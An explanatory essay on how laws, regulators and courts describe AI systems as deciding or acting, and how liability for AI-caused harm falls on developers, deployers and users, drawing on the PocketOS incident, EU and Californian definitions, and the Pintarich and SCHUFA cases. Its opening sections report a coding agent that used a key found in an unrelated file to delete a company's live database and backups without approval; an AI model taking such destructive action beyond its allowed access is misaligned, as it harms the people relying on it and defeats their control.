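# How statutes and courts describe what AI systems do, and who is liable as a result

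## How liability is assigned and what agentive language is

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, a broken contract or an offence. Only a person can bear it, and in law a person is either a human being or an organisation with legal personality, such as a company. AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, and that a court has to find a person who is responsible for it. Statutes, judgments and news reports nevertheless describe these systems as deciding, promising and going rogue. Lawyers then have to reason from sentences about something that cannot be a defendant, and the choice of subject and verb may affect whom they try to hold liable instead.

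On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. An AI agent is software that pursues a task over several steps and acts on other systems without anyone approving each step. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies largely on PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a credential problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The block held the live data, and the backups were stored where the same deletion erased them. Railway did not require confirmation for the deletion. It later restored the data.

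"The agent deleted the database" and "the company's software deleted the database" both describe this event correctly. A reader of the first sentence can blame the agent and see PocketOS as its victim. The possessive in the second directs the reader to the software's owner, and the reader will probably ask why the company ran software that could do this. But "the company" could be PocketOS, which ran the software, Cursor's maker, which supplied it, or Anthropic, which built the model. Neither sentence mentions Railway or the key left in a file. A speaker's grammar also doesn't settle whom the speaker blames. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane says the coding agent "deleted our production database", yet Crane also told readers that this was not a story about one bad agent, and blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems before it has built the safeguards.

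Agentive language presents an AI system as the doer of an act. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, wrote that the system "independently chose" to fix an issue by wiping the data. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), uses the phrase "autonomous decision" for the same event. Intentional framing describes a system through mental states such as wanting, knowing or intending. The agent's own output used this framing when it was asked to explain itself: "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." Instrumental framing describes the system as a tool or product through which a person acts, as in "PocketOS wiped its own database with a coding tool". The labels can overlap, as in "The company's software deleted the database", which has an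 agentive verb and an instrumental noun.

People use mental verbs for machines because the verbs help with prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considered someone playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its next move from the state of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for either method. The player could instead assume that the machine had certain goals and information, and work out the most rational move given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Taking it doesn't require believing that machines have minds, because the calculation is the same whether the player speaks of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications. The choice of stance is practical and depends on the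 task, so an opponent does best with the intentional stance and a repairman with the physical one. Dennett also distinguished the technical term "Intentionality" from the everyday notion of intending to do something, which is the notion that matters in a criminal court.

Describing an AI system as an agent can help people predict its behaviour but still do harm when lawmakers rely on that description. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". By 2020 it considered this status unnecessary, on the grounds that what AI systems do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The technology had not become simpler in those years, and Soh's *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* attributes the change to how each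 resolution conceived of the machines, first as autonomous beings and then as software that people had programmed. Soh argues that much legal writing on AI shows what psychologists call dispositionism, the habit of explaining behaviour by inner character and overlooking the surroundings. Two resolutions are weak evidence for this argument. Experts had attacked the 2017 proposal in an open letter, which may have influenced Parliament as much as any change in how it conceived of the machines. Experiments are needed to find out whether wording changes whom ordinary readers blame.

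### The routes to liability

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. Part of proving causation is the "but for" test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A defendant can reply that a later, independent event broke the chain of causation. English lawyers call this an intervening cause, and American lawyers call it a superseding cause, meaning one that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

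Foreseeability and the chain of causation are the elements that a description of the AI can most easily affect. Saying that the PocketOS agent "independently chose" to delete the data gives a defendant part of an argument that the agent's choice was an intervening event. The intentional stance, however, helps the plaintiff. Anyone who treated the agent as determined to finish its task could have predicted that it might try any key it found, which makes the harm look foreseeable.

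The Law Commission considered an imaginary household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover, even though its makers tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. The makers might argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. But a claimant need not show that anyone could foresee the exact mechanism, and a robot that moves about the same rooms as an infant might foreseeably hurt the child somehow. The claim may still fail, because makers who took every reasonable precaution may have breached no duty. The Commission also pointed out that if people expect AI to behave unexpectedly, every harm it causes may count as foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer help distinguish strong claims from weak ones.

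The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took a firmer view in a July 2026 legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. In its central passage, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI "acting autonomously", unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This wording is agentive, but it still puts liability on people. The taskforce also warned, as the Law Gazette reported, that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants struggle to prove causation.

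Product liability covers harm from defective products and is mostly strict, so the claimant need not prove fault. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) summarises the American rules. A product is defective if something went wrong in its manufacture, if its design carries more risk than benefit, or if its warnings are inadequate. For a design defect, the claimant commonly has to point to a safer and affordable alternative, which makes the maker's care relevant again. In a case like PocketOS, an obvious candidate would be a compulsory confirmation before any deletion.

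Wording has the most effect on an earlier element, which is whether the system is a product at all. In the United States, whether software is a product is a question of fact, and Gabison and Xian think agents come to resemble services as they grow more autonomous. Harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim. A developer may therefore be more exposed to the stricter rule of product liability if it insists that its agent is only a tool than if it advertises it as a digital employee. English law has a cruder threshold, which calling software a tool does not affect. Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, reports in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely to cover pure software, because it is probably not "goods".

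Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer for an employee. Whittaker explains that because it needs two persons, the Taskforce ruled it out for the acts of an AI system, but not for those of a human employee who misuses one. A word like "agent" can make an AI system look like the other wrongdoer that vicarious liability requires. A legal agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. Gabison and Xian doubt that present AI agents can really agree, although they also think that negligence with possible vicarious liability may suit autonomous agents better than product rules do. A claimant who cannot establish vicarious liability can still argue that the principal was itself careless in selecting or supervising the system. Some duties also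 apply whatever the wording. For example, an NHS trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a developer's defective tool.

In contract, liability usually depends on rules of attribution, which treat an act, statement or mental state as that of a particular person. Soh points out that the law has many such rules. Companies answer for employees, and the keeper of an animal may answer for its bite. These rules usually rest on control or something like it. When a chatbot on a company's website quotes a price, the way the chatbot is described could affect whose statement the court takes the quote to be. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* refers to a court that treated a chatbot's replies as the company's rather than an independent third party's. The Taskforce took a similar view of negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which someone relies), saying that liability generally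 follows if a person held out the chatbot as communicating on their behalf. It left open how AI systems form contracts.

Most offences, and some civil claims, require proof of a mental state. The Law Commission's example is section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly to draw someone into certain agreements. Suppose a company hands all its correspondence with investors to an AI system. The system starts sending false statements because they persuade better, and no employee reads the messages. The Commission says the knowledge that counts is the person's, not the AI's. For a company, that generally means the knowledge of a human whose state of mind the court can attribute to the company. Knowledge is hard to prove here because nobody read the messages. Recklessness may be hard to prove too, because it requires that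 the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. "The system lied to investors" might be a fair summary of events, but it would not prove knowledge or recklessness. Gabison and Xian suggest, however, that an analysis of an agent's behaviour might one day show whether it intended an act.

### Four places where agentive words occur

How much a verb matters depends on where it appears. Only operative wording, the words in a rule that a court must apply to reach a result, binds directly. In section 89 this wording includes the verb "make", since the accused must have made the statement. The Law Commission assumed that the company "made" what its system sent, but a court could not assume this. If the judge held that the system, not the company, had made the statement, the prosecution would fail before the court considered knowledge.

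A statutory definition has legal effect only through the rules that use the defined term. The Law Commission's definition of an AI system, borrowed from an OECD working group, describes a system that "infers" how to generate outputs, including "decisions". A legislature that copies this definition determines which systems its duties cover. Copying it does not establish that a system, rather than the bank or hospital running it, made a particular decision, though a judge might use the definition to help interpret an unclear duty.

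In common-law countries, the reasoning a judge needed to reach a ruling can bind lower courts. A passing phrase such as "the chatbot promised" does not bind them, however often later advocates quote it, though it may persuade them. Texts from outside the courts can also persuade judges. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements, although none of these is law.

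Pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case, can be expected to use partisan wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, complains that verbs like "decide" and "refuse" make software sound like an employee who ignored company policy. Such wording suits a defendant who wants distance from the act. It can also suit a claimant, who may argue that a system that acts by itself needed closer supervision. The judge does not have to adopt either side's verbs.

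The think tank Brookings argued in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) that "AI makes a decision" conflates a system producing an output with someone deciding to use it, and that lawmakers should reserve "decide" in statutes for people and institutions. The commentary cites no case in which the wording changed the result. Its distinction works well for a credit score that a bank officer reads before refusing a loan. It works less well for PocketOS, where the output was the deletion command, which ran without anyone approving it.

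### Developer, deployer and user

The same incident shows who might be held liable. A developer builds or trains the AI system or the model inside it. Here, Anthropic developed the model and Cursor's maker developed the coding tool. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own activity, in this case PocketOS. The user is the person who gives the system its task, here whoever set the agent to work on the test copy. Railway fits none of these roles, although its setup allowed the deletion. The Taskforce's longer list of participants includes hosting suppliers as a separate category.

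According to Whittaker, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly escapes liability for uses it could not foresee. A coding tool is more narrowly targeted than the model inside it, but that doesn't determine whether either developer was careless.

When an AI system acts over many steps, the user approves a goal and may never see the individual acts. The Law Commission gives the example of someone who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into steps, searches, compares options, pays, and perhaps negotiates with a hotel's own agent. If a booking goes wrong, no human has approved that particular booking. A claimant then has to argue about what kinds of act the user or deployer should have expected, and what limits they set beforehand.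 At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds, so a supervisor watching the screen could have done little. The precautions that could have helped were earlier limits on which keys the agent could access and what Railway's system would do without confirmation.

Gabison and Xian think a person who chooses an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then delegates parts of the work to other agents, they think the claim against the person is more likely to be negligent supervision. If a court cannot determine which party caused which part of the harm, it may hold each responsible party liable for all of it.

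On a long-horizon task, an agent works for days or weeks and chooses its own intermediate steps, so the harmful act is even further removed from the instruction. People also have more chances to check the agent's work. The Taskforce lists a user's failure to intervene when errors first emerged as an example of fault that can reduce an injured party's damages, and there are far more chances to fail in this way during a three-week run than during a nine-second one.

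## How definitions and official guidance describe what AI does

The definitions of AI in EU and Californian law follow, often word for word, one by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Member countries revised that definition in 2023, and the OECD's *What is AI?* shows the changes. In the old wording, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined" objectives. The revision uses a more technical verb, so the system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a decision is one example of an output. The objectives are "explicit or implicit" instead of "human-defined", so the definition no longer mentions humans.

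EU legislators adopted most of this text in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. They wrote in Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", but they kept a phrase about autonomy that the OECD had just dropped. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, combines two earlier definitions. Its verb and its wording on objectives match the OECD's, while its opening words, "an engineered or machine-based system", match a 2023 framework by the US standards agency NIST. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes the NIST wording.

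| | OECD before 2023 | OECD since 2023 | AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | makes predictions etc. | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | can "infer" how to generate outputs |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Outputs listed | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same, plus content | none |
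| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | "varies in its level" |
| Change after release | no mention | "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness" | no mention |

Because California's legislature left out the list of outputs, the word "decisions" does not appear in its definition at all. In the EU it does, and according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, decisions are "conclusions or choices made by a system". That sounds like a claim about machine judgment, but the Commission's example is more modest. Recruitment software that suggests a candidate produces a recommendation as long as a person evaluates the suggestion. If the software applies it automatically, the same output is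 a decision. The label depends on whether a human step remains, and nobody needs a theory of what happens inside the machine to apply it. (Data protection law has its own test for automated decisions.)

### What "objectives" and "autonomy" mean

"Objectives" also has a technical meaning. The European Commission describes an explicit objective as a goal that the developer encodes directly, for example as a formula that scores the system's errors during training. An implicit objective is one that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or from the assumptions behind it. The OECD gives the example of a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights. Obeying the law is an implicit objective of this system, because the software contains no instruction to do so but its designer clearly had that aim. Implicit objectives are harder to identify in language models, which learn to imitate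 human text, because their engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in that text.

The AI Act distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use "intended by the provider". A provider is, roughly, a developer that markets an AI system or puts it to use under its own name, so the Act attributes the intention to a person or an organisation. An AI office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. The provider states this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so an inspector can identify it without examining the model.

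The term "objectives" is harder to apply to an agent on a long task. The OECD accepts that some systems develop "implicit sub-objectives", and getting past the credential problem at PocketOS was arguably one of these. The OECD also maintains that objective-setting "can always be traced back to a human" who started the system's development. Even if that is true, it is little help in choosing a defendant, because in the PocketOS case it leads to the developers and leaves out the user who set the task and the company that ran the agent.

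The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after humans have delegated work to it. EU legislators defined it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which the Commission interprets broadly. A system qualifies even if a person has to enter every input by hand, as long as that person does not control or exactly specify the output. Only fully manual systems are excluded. A spam filter and a coding agent that runs for three weeks are therefore both autonomous under Article 3(1), but this classification does not indicate whether a human should be held responsible for either of them.

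### What regulators write about agents

The AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission describes agents in plain functional terms in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its help site. An agent must be able to process input from its environment and "execute actions" that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls (structured requests to other software). Agents are not a separate legal category, and the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

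Other public bodies use more mental verbs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its yearly forecast of technology trends, *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), says that agentic systems "reason and plan" and that there is a risk they "might autonomously determine new uses for personal data". The report explains the first two verbs: reasoning means making inferences about how to achieve a goal, and planning means identifying and coordinating the actions that would achieve it.

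The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has used both styles. In a January 2026 report, excerpted in Data Protection Report (2026), it defined an agent as software or a system that can "carry out processes or tasks", and agentic AI as models connected to tools such as databases and memory. Osmond and Jego also quote the ICO describing systems that "make decisions and take actions independently".

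Their survey also includes New South Wales, New Zealand and Singapore. New South Wales tells its public servants that agents can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". New Zealand's business ministry describes a system "designing its workflow" and making decisions. Singapore's 2020 framework covers AI in general, which it defines as technologies that "seek to simulate human traits" such as reasoning and perception. It describes the AI system as having "full control" when no human oversees the execution of decisions. The OECD chose "infers" for its formal definition, but later wrote in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that agents "perceive and act on their environment".

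### The critique in "Mind the Gap"

Osmond and Jego compared eleven such texts, one of them a bank's press release, with technical documentation from six AI companies. They describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model generates text, and the surrounding software reads part of that text as a function call, executes it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until some condition ends the run. People write the code that runs the loop and choose which tools and data the agent can reach, and an auditor can inspect all of this. Osmond and Jego argue that regulators who define agents by their reasoning will try to supervise a machine's judgment, and so will target "an anthropomorphic fiction rather than a set of auditable engineering decisions".

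One of their main examples is the EDPS's warning about new uses of data. They object that the warning treats the software like an employee who reconsiders the job. If an agent uses data in a way nobody wanted, they write, a developer failed to restrict its access. PocketOS fits this account, because an inspector could have found both weak points before the agent ran.

The case against "learn" is also good. New South Wales describes agents that adapt "continuously through learning", but in a standard deployment the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. The system stores text from earlier sessions and feeds it back to the model. A rule requiring recertification whenever a system learned could therefore apply to one whose model had not changed. The system's behaviour can still change, however, and an agent with three weeks of its own notes may respond to an instruction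 quite differently than it did on the first day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agentic systems with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. That problem remains whether or not the drift is called learning.

Other parts of the critique are weaker. Osmond and Jego attribute to the European Commission a report in which agents make "judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs". The European Commission's *Agentic AI* (2026), a notice on a Commission website, lists the StepUp StartUps Consortium as the report's publisher. The Commission's own answer on agents contains no such description.

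There is also a tension in their account of control. They write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its permissions, its surrounding code and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Yet when they discuss a proposal for AI that checks its own actions against a treaty, they call the check "merely advanced prompt engineering" rather than a structural constraint. The second view seems right, because a prompt only influences what an agent does. Permissions do limit what it can do, but nobody has specified each step within those limits. Elsewhere they call an agent's intermediate actions "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". That phrase would help a developer defend a negligence claim more than "the system decided" would, so mechanical description can also excuse people.

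### Who bears the duties

Osmond and Jego predict that a framework that misdescribes AI will assign liability to the wrong entities. The wording of the rules gives limited support for this prediction.

The OECD's definition "intentionally does not address" liability, which in the organisation's view ultimately rests with humans. In the AI Act, the word "infers" helps determine what is covered, since software that does not infer is outside the Act. The Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets, database sorting and some long-established statistical methods on this basis. Where the Act does apply, its duties fall on providers, deployers and other operators. Article 3 defines both providers and deployers as natural or legal persons, public authorities or other bodies. The Commission adds that the Act will impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. California's section also concerns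 defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI, and it bars them from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Commission's answer on agents most closely links how a model is described to what its provider must do. A model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" when the authorities decide whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk, and the provider of a designated model must manage those risks. An official who misjudged the model's autonomy could wrongly impose this duty on the provider or fail to impose it.

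Osmond and Jego's best example of misdirected responsibility is a company that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and gives it write access to a customer database. They argue that the Act's split between provider and deployer cannot handle this case, because the company has transformed what the model's maker supplied. But they treat the provider as the maker of the underlying model, whereas Article 3(3) also covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, which can include using it themselves. Article 3(68) calls someone who builds a system around another company's model a "downstream provider". The company in the example may well be both provider and deployer. These definitions do not settle how a court would divide compensation between it and the model's maker.

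In data protection, the EDPS's verb "determine" is riskier than "reason", because the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, defines a controller as the person or body that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A company might argue that its agent determined the new purpose, so nobody was the controller for it. This argument should fail, because software is not one of the kinds of person or body that the GDPR lists. The UK's ICO has rejected the same reasoning, in a report quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026): "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". The report is not formal guidance, as JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes. Spain's regulator took the same approach in February 2026. It expects the controller to design and document an agent's data flows, according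 to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

The EDPS still sees a "potential accountability gap", because responsibility might lie with the developer, the deployer as controller, or a user who gave bad instructions. All three are people or organisations, and using a more mechanical verb for what the AI system does would not help determine which of them is responsible.

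Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, an American bill, comes closer to placing a duty on the machine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require covered AI agents to operate under documented and revocable user authorisation and to keep records of their actions. An agent cannot be fined for missing records, so a statute that used only the summary's words would need another clause to identify which company pays.

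### The case for functional verbs

"The agent plans" briefly conveys that software breaks a goal into steps that no person specified. "The model predicts the next piece of text" is just as accurate, but it applies equally to a chatbot writing a poem and an agent deleting a database, so a regulator who had only that description could not tell which of the two needs supervision. Dennett's chess player talked about the computer's goals for a similar reason. Osmond and Jego criticise the New South Wales wording but need such verbs themselves. Their proposed definition is close to that wording and says that an agentic system pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

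A definition that mentions the loop a model runs in and the tools it can use could separate writing a poem from deleting data without any mental vocabulary, but only for today's designs. A developer could build a system with the same powers in a different way and escape the rule. Definitions based on design already leave out some powerful systems. The EDPS and the OECD both reserve "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, so a single coding agent with access to a live database does not qualify, however much damage it can do. Osmond and Jego rightly object to this, but their objection applies to definitions based on design generally. The Commission avoids the problem in its guidelines by tying autonomy to a system's ability to interact with its surroundings rather than to any technique.

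*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a more practical approach, advising providers to begin by listing everything the agent does to the outside world, where data travels, which other systems the agent connects to and whom it affects, rather than by classifying the agent's architecture. Such an inventory would be full of agentive verbs, such as "reads this mailbox", "writes to that database" and "pays these suppliers". These verbs are harmless because anyone can check them against a log, but no log entry could confirm that the agent "understands what the customer needs".

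### More operational wording

Brookings wants statutes to reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and to say that systems detect, classify, cluster, score, rank or optimise. It also says lawmakers should name the actors. In its example, "AI verifies identity" becomes a statement that a particular contractor deploys, under defined thresholds, a face-matching algorithm that a particular developer trained on specified datasets. The new version is much longer, but it identifies two possible defendants and something to test. Brookings similarly argues that a procurement specification requiring a system to "see an apple" is less useful than one that sets the image conditions, performance threshold and tolerable error.

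Brookings concedes that "agent", "learning" and "memory" have legitimate technical origins, and it expects better wording to improve results only "at the margin". Its list of verbs suits software that sorts and scores, but none of them covers sending an email, paying a hotel or deleting a storage volume. For AI agents, its advice to name the actors is therefore more useful than its vocabulary. For example, the record-keeping requirement in Warner's bill, "Covered AI agents must maintain records of their actions", could become "A company that offers an AI agent must keep a record of every action the agent takes". The second version still describes the agent as acting but gives the duty to the company. The drafter then has to decide whether "offers" refers to the developer of the model, the maker of the shopping app built on it, or both, which the first version left open.

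## When a machine's output counts as a decision

The definitions of AI list "decision" as one of several outputs, but under other legal rules a right or duty exists only if someone has made a decision. An Australian taxpayer avoids an interest charge if an official decides to waive it, and a European loan applicant has special rights against whoever makes an automated decision about them. Courts in such cases have to work out what counts as a decision, and they have used at least three senses of the word.

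A decision can be the mental act of considering a question and reaching a conclusion. It can be an output that settles a matter, such as a letter cancelling a debt, whatever its sender was thinking. Or it can be a step that a human then relies on, such as a credit score that a bank clerk reads before refusing a loan.

Suppose a credit agency's software gives an applicant a low score, and a bank clerk glances at the score and sends a standard refusal. If a decision is a mental act, the applicant has to show that the clerk considered the application, but it may be that nobody did. If a decision is the output that settles the matter, the refusal letter is enough, and the bank is responsible for it. If the score the clerk relied on also counts as a decision, the applicant has a case against the credit agency too.

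### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of Australian tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Celantano wrote in his note of a phone call with Pintarich that the office wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

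Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was only about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich money, and he paid on time. The tax office then told his accountant that it was still reviewing the interest. It twice refused to waive the interest, then waived a small part in May 2016.

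In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the letter had already used up the tax office's power to waive the interest, so the office could not decide the question again. All three judges agreed with his reading of the letter, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he had the power to waive so much, although he did.

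The majority took this test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case about when a tribunal member's decision became final. The member had plainly made up his mind, so nobody needed to ask whether a decision can exist without any thought behind it. The case is therefore weak support for the test.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of human thought behind every decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority and the file, and he meant to send a letter. Justice Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking it.

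Under this approach, a mistaken letter would not always bind the agency. The tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, but it chose not to. The two approaches differ mainly in who bears the risk of a faulty template. Justice Kerr would require the agency to show why its apparent decision should not stand, while under the majority's approach the recipient may learn years later that there was never a decision to rely on.

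Pintarich still owed most of the interest, and the court ordered him to pay the tax office's costs. Justice Kerr pointed out that the bank might have suffered too, because it had lent money it might otherwise have kept. The majority conceded "some perceived unfairness" but thought such cases "unlikely to arise very often". That was optimistic even in 2018, because Celantano had given evidence that there were "hundreds of template letters around". An agency that drafts its letters with a language model will send many more that no official has read.

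Pintarich also lost partly because of how his lawyers ran the case. During the appeal, the judges asked whether he wished to rely on contract or on estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. Neither argument required proof that Celantano had made up his mind about the interest. But Pintarich had not raised them at trial, when the tax office could have called evidence in reply, and all three judges refused to allow them. According to Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office has since endorsed the requirement of a mental process.

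The Federal Court of Australia majority accepted that their mental test for a decision might not suit every issue. If it applied to every issue, a fully automated system would never make decisions, so a person whom it wrongly refused a benefit might have no decision to challenge. The majority discussed a Western Australian case in which a council had approved one polo tournament on a beach, which ruled out a rival tournament there on the same day. The court in that case held that the council had also decided to refuse the rival, at least for the purposes of the legislation on reviews, even though nobody had turned their mind to a refusal. The majority saw no conflict with their own approach. Australian courts could therefore let people challenge automated refusals and still let agencies disown automated letters in a citizen's favour.

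### Australian reform since Pintarich

Australian statutes can attribute a system's decision to a person, so that nobody has to prove what an official was thinking. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The legislation must also nominate somebody, by position or title, as ultimately responsible, and it typically provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by the nominated person". The note calls for a natural person, but its list of usual choices includes an entity with its own legal personality. The clause covers only the systems that the statute authorises, so it would not necessarily help someone in Pintarich's position, who received a letter produced from an ordinary template.

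A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, went further. Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* quotes the bill as allowing automation where there is "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". Many powers, including the interest power in Pintarich's case, depend on an official being satisfied of something. The last quoted phrase appears to let software produce the result that used to require that state of mind.

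The bill passed in August 2026 (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describes the new powers more modestly, as permission to "use computer systems for some administrative tasks" such as processing claims. An amendment requires the scheme's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. In a submission on the original bill, the Human Technology Institute (2026) objected to "hidden limitations on internal and external review". If review is limited, naming a responsible official does little to help a person overturn the decision.

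Australia has no general statute on automated decisions by government. A consultation on reform closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), but the department was still consulting in September 2026. That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). An article on her website (2026) describes government support as unlikely and mentions the robodebt scandal, in which the government wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing it money.

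### SCHUFA and the credit score

Pintarich needed the letter to be a decision so that he could hold the tax office to it. In the SCHUFA case, the company responsible for an earlier step would have duties only if that step was a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts any "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

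SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments and gives it to lenders, who grant or refuse the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Cloisters, *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

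If SCHUFA only prepared the decision and the bank made it, an applicant could be left without protection against either. SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that its decision was not solely automated because a clerk had been involved. The GDPR also gives people a right to information about the logic behind automated decisions, but a bank that buys scores may not know how SCHUFA calculates them. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies this loss of protection as one of the court's two arguments.

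The other argument concerned the effect on applicants. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal by the bank. If so, the score largely determines the outcome before a clerk reviews the application. SCHUFA's computers produce the score automatically, which satisfies the "solely" condition, and a refused loan is a significant effect. The CJEU therefore treated SCHUFA as engaging in automated decision-making whenever a lender draws strongly on its score. SCHUFA then needs a ground that Article 22 permits and must provide the required safeguards. The bank remains responsible too, since the duty falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender", according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption allowed the scoring,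 according to Michalsons.

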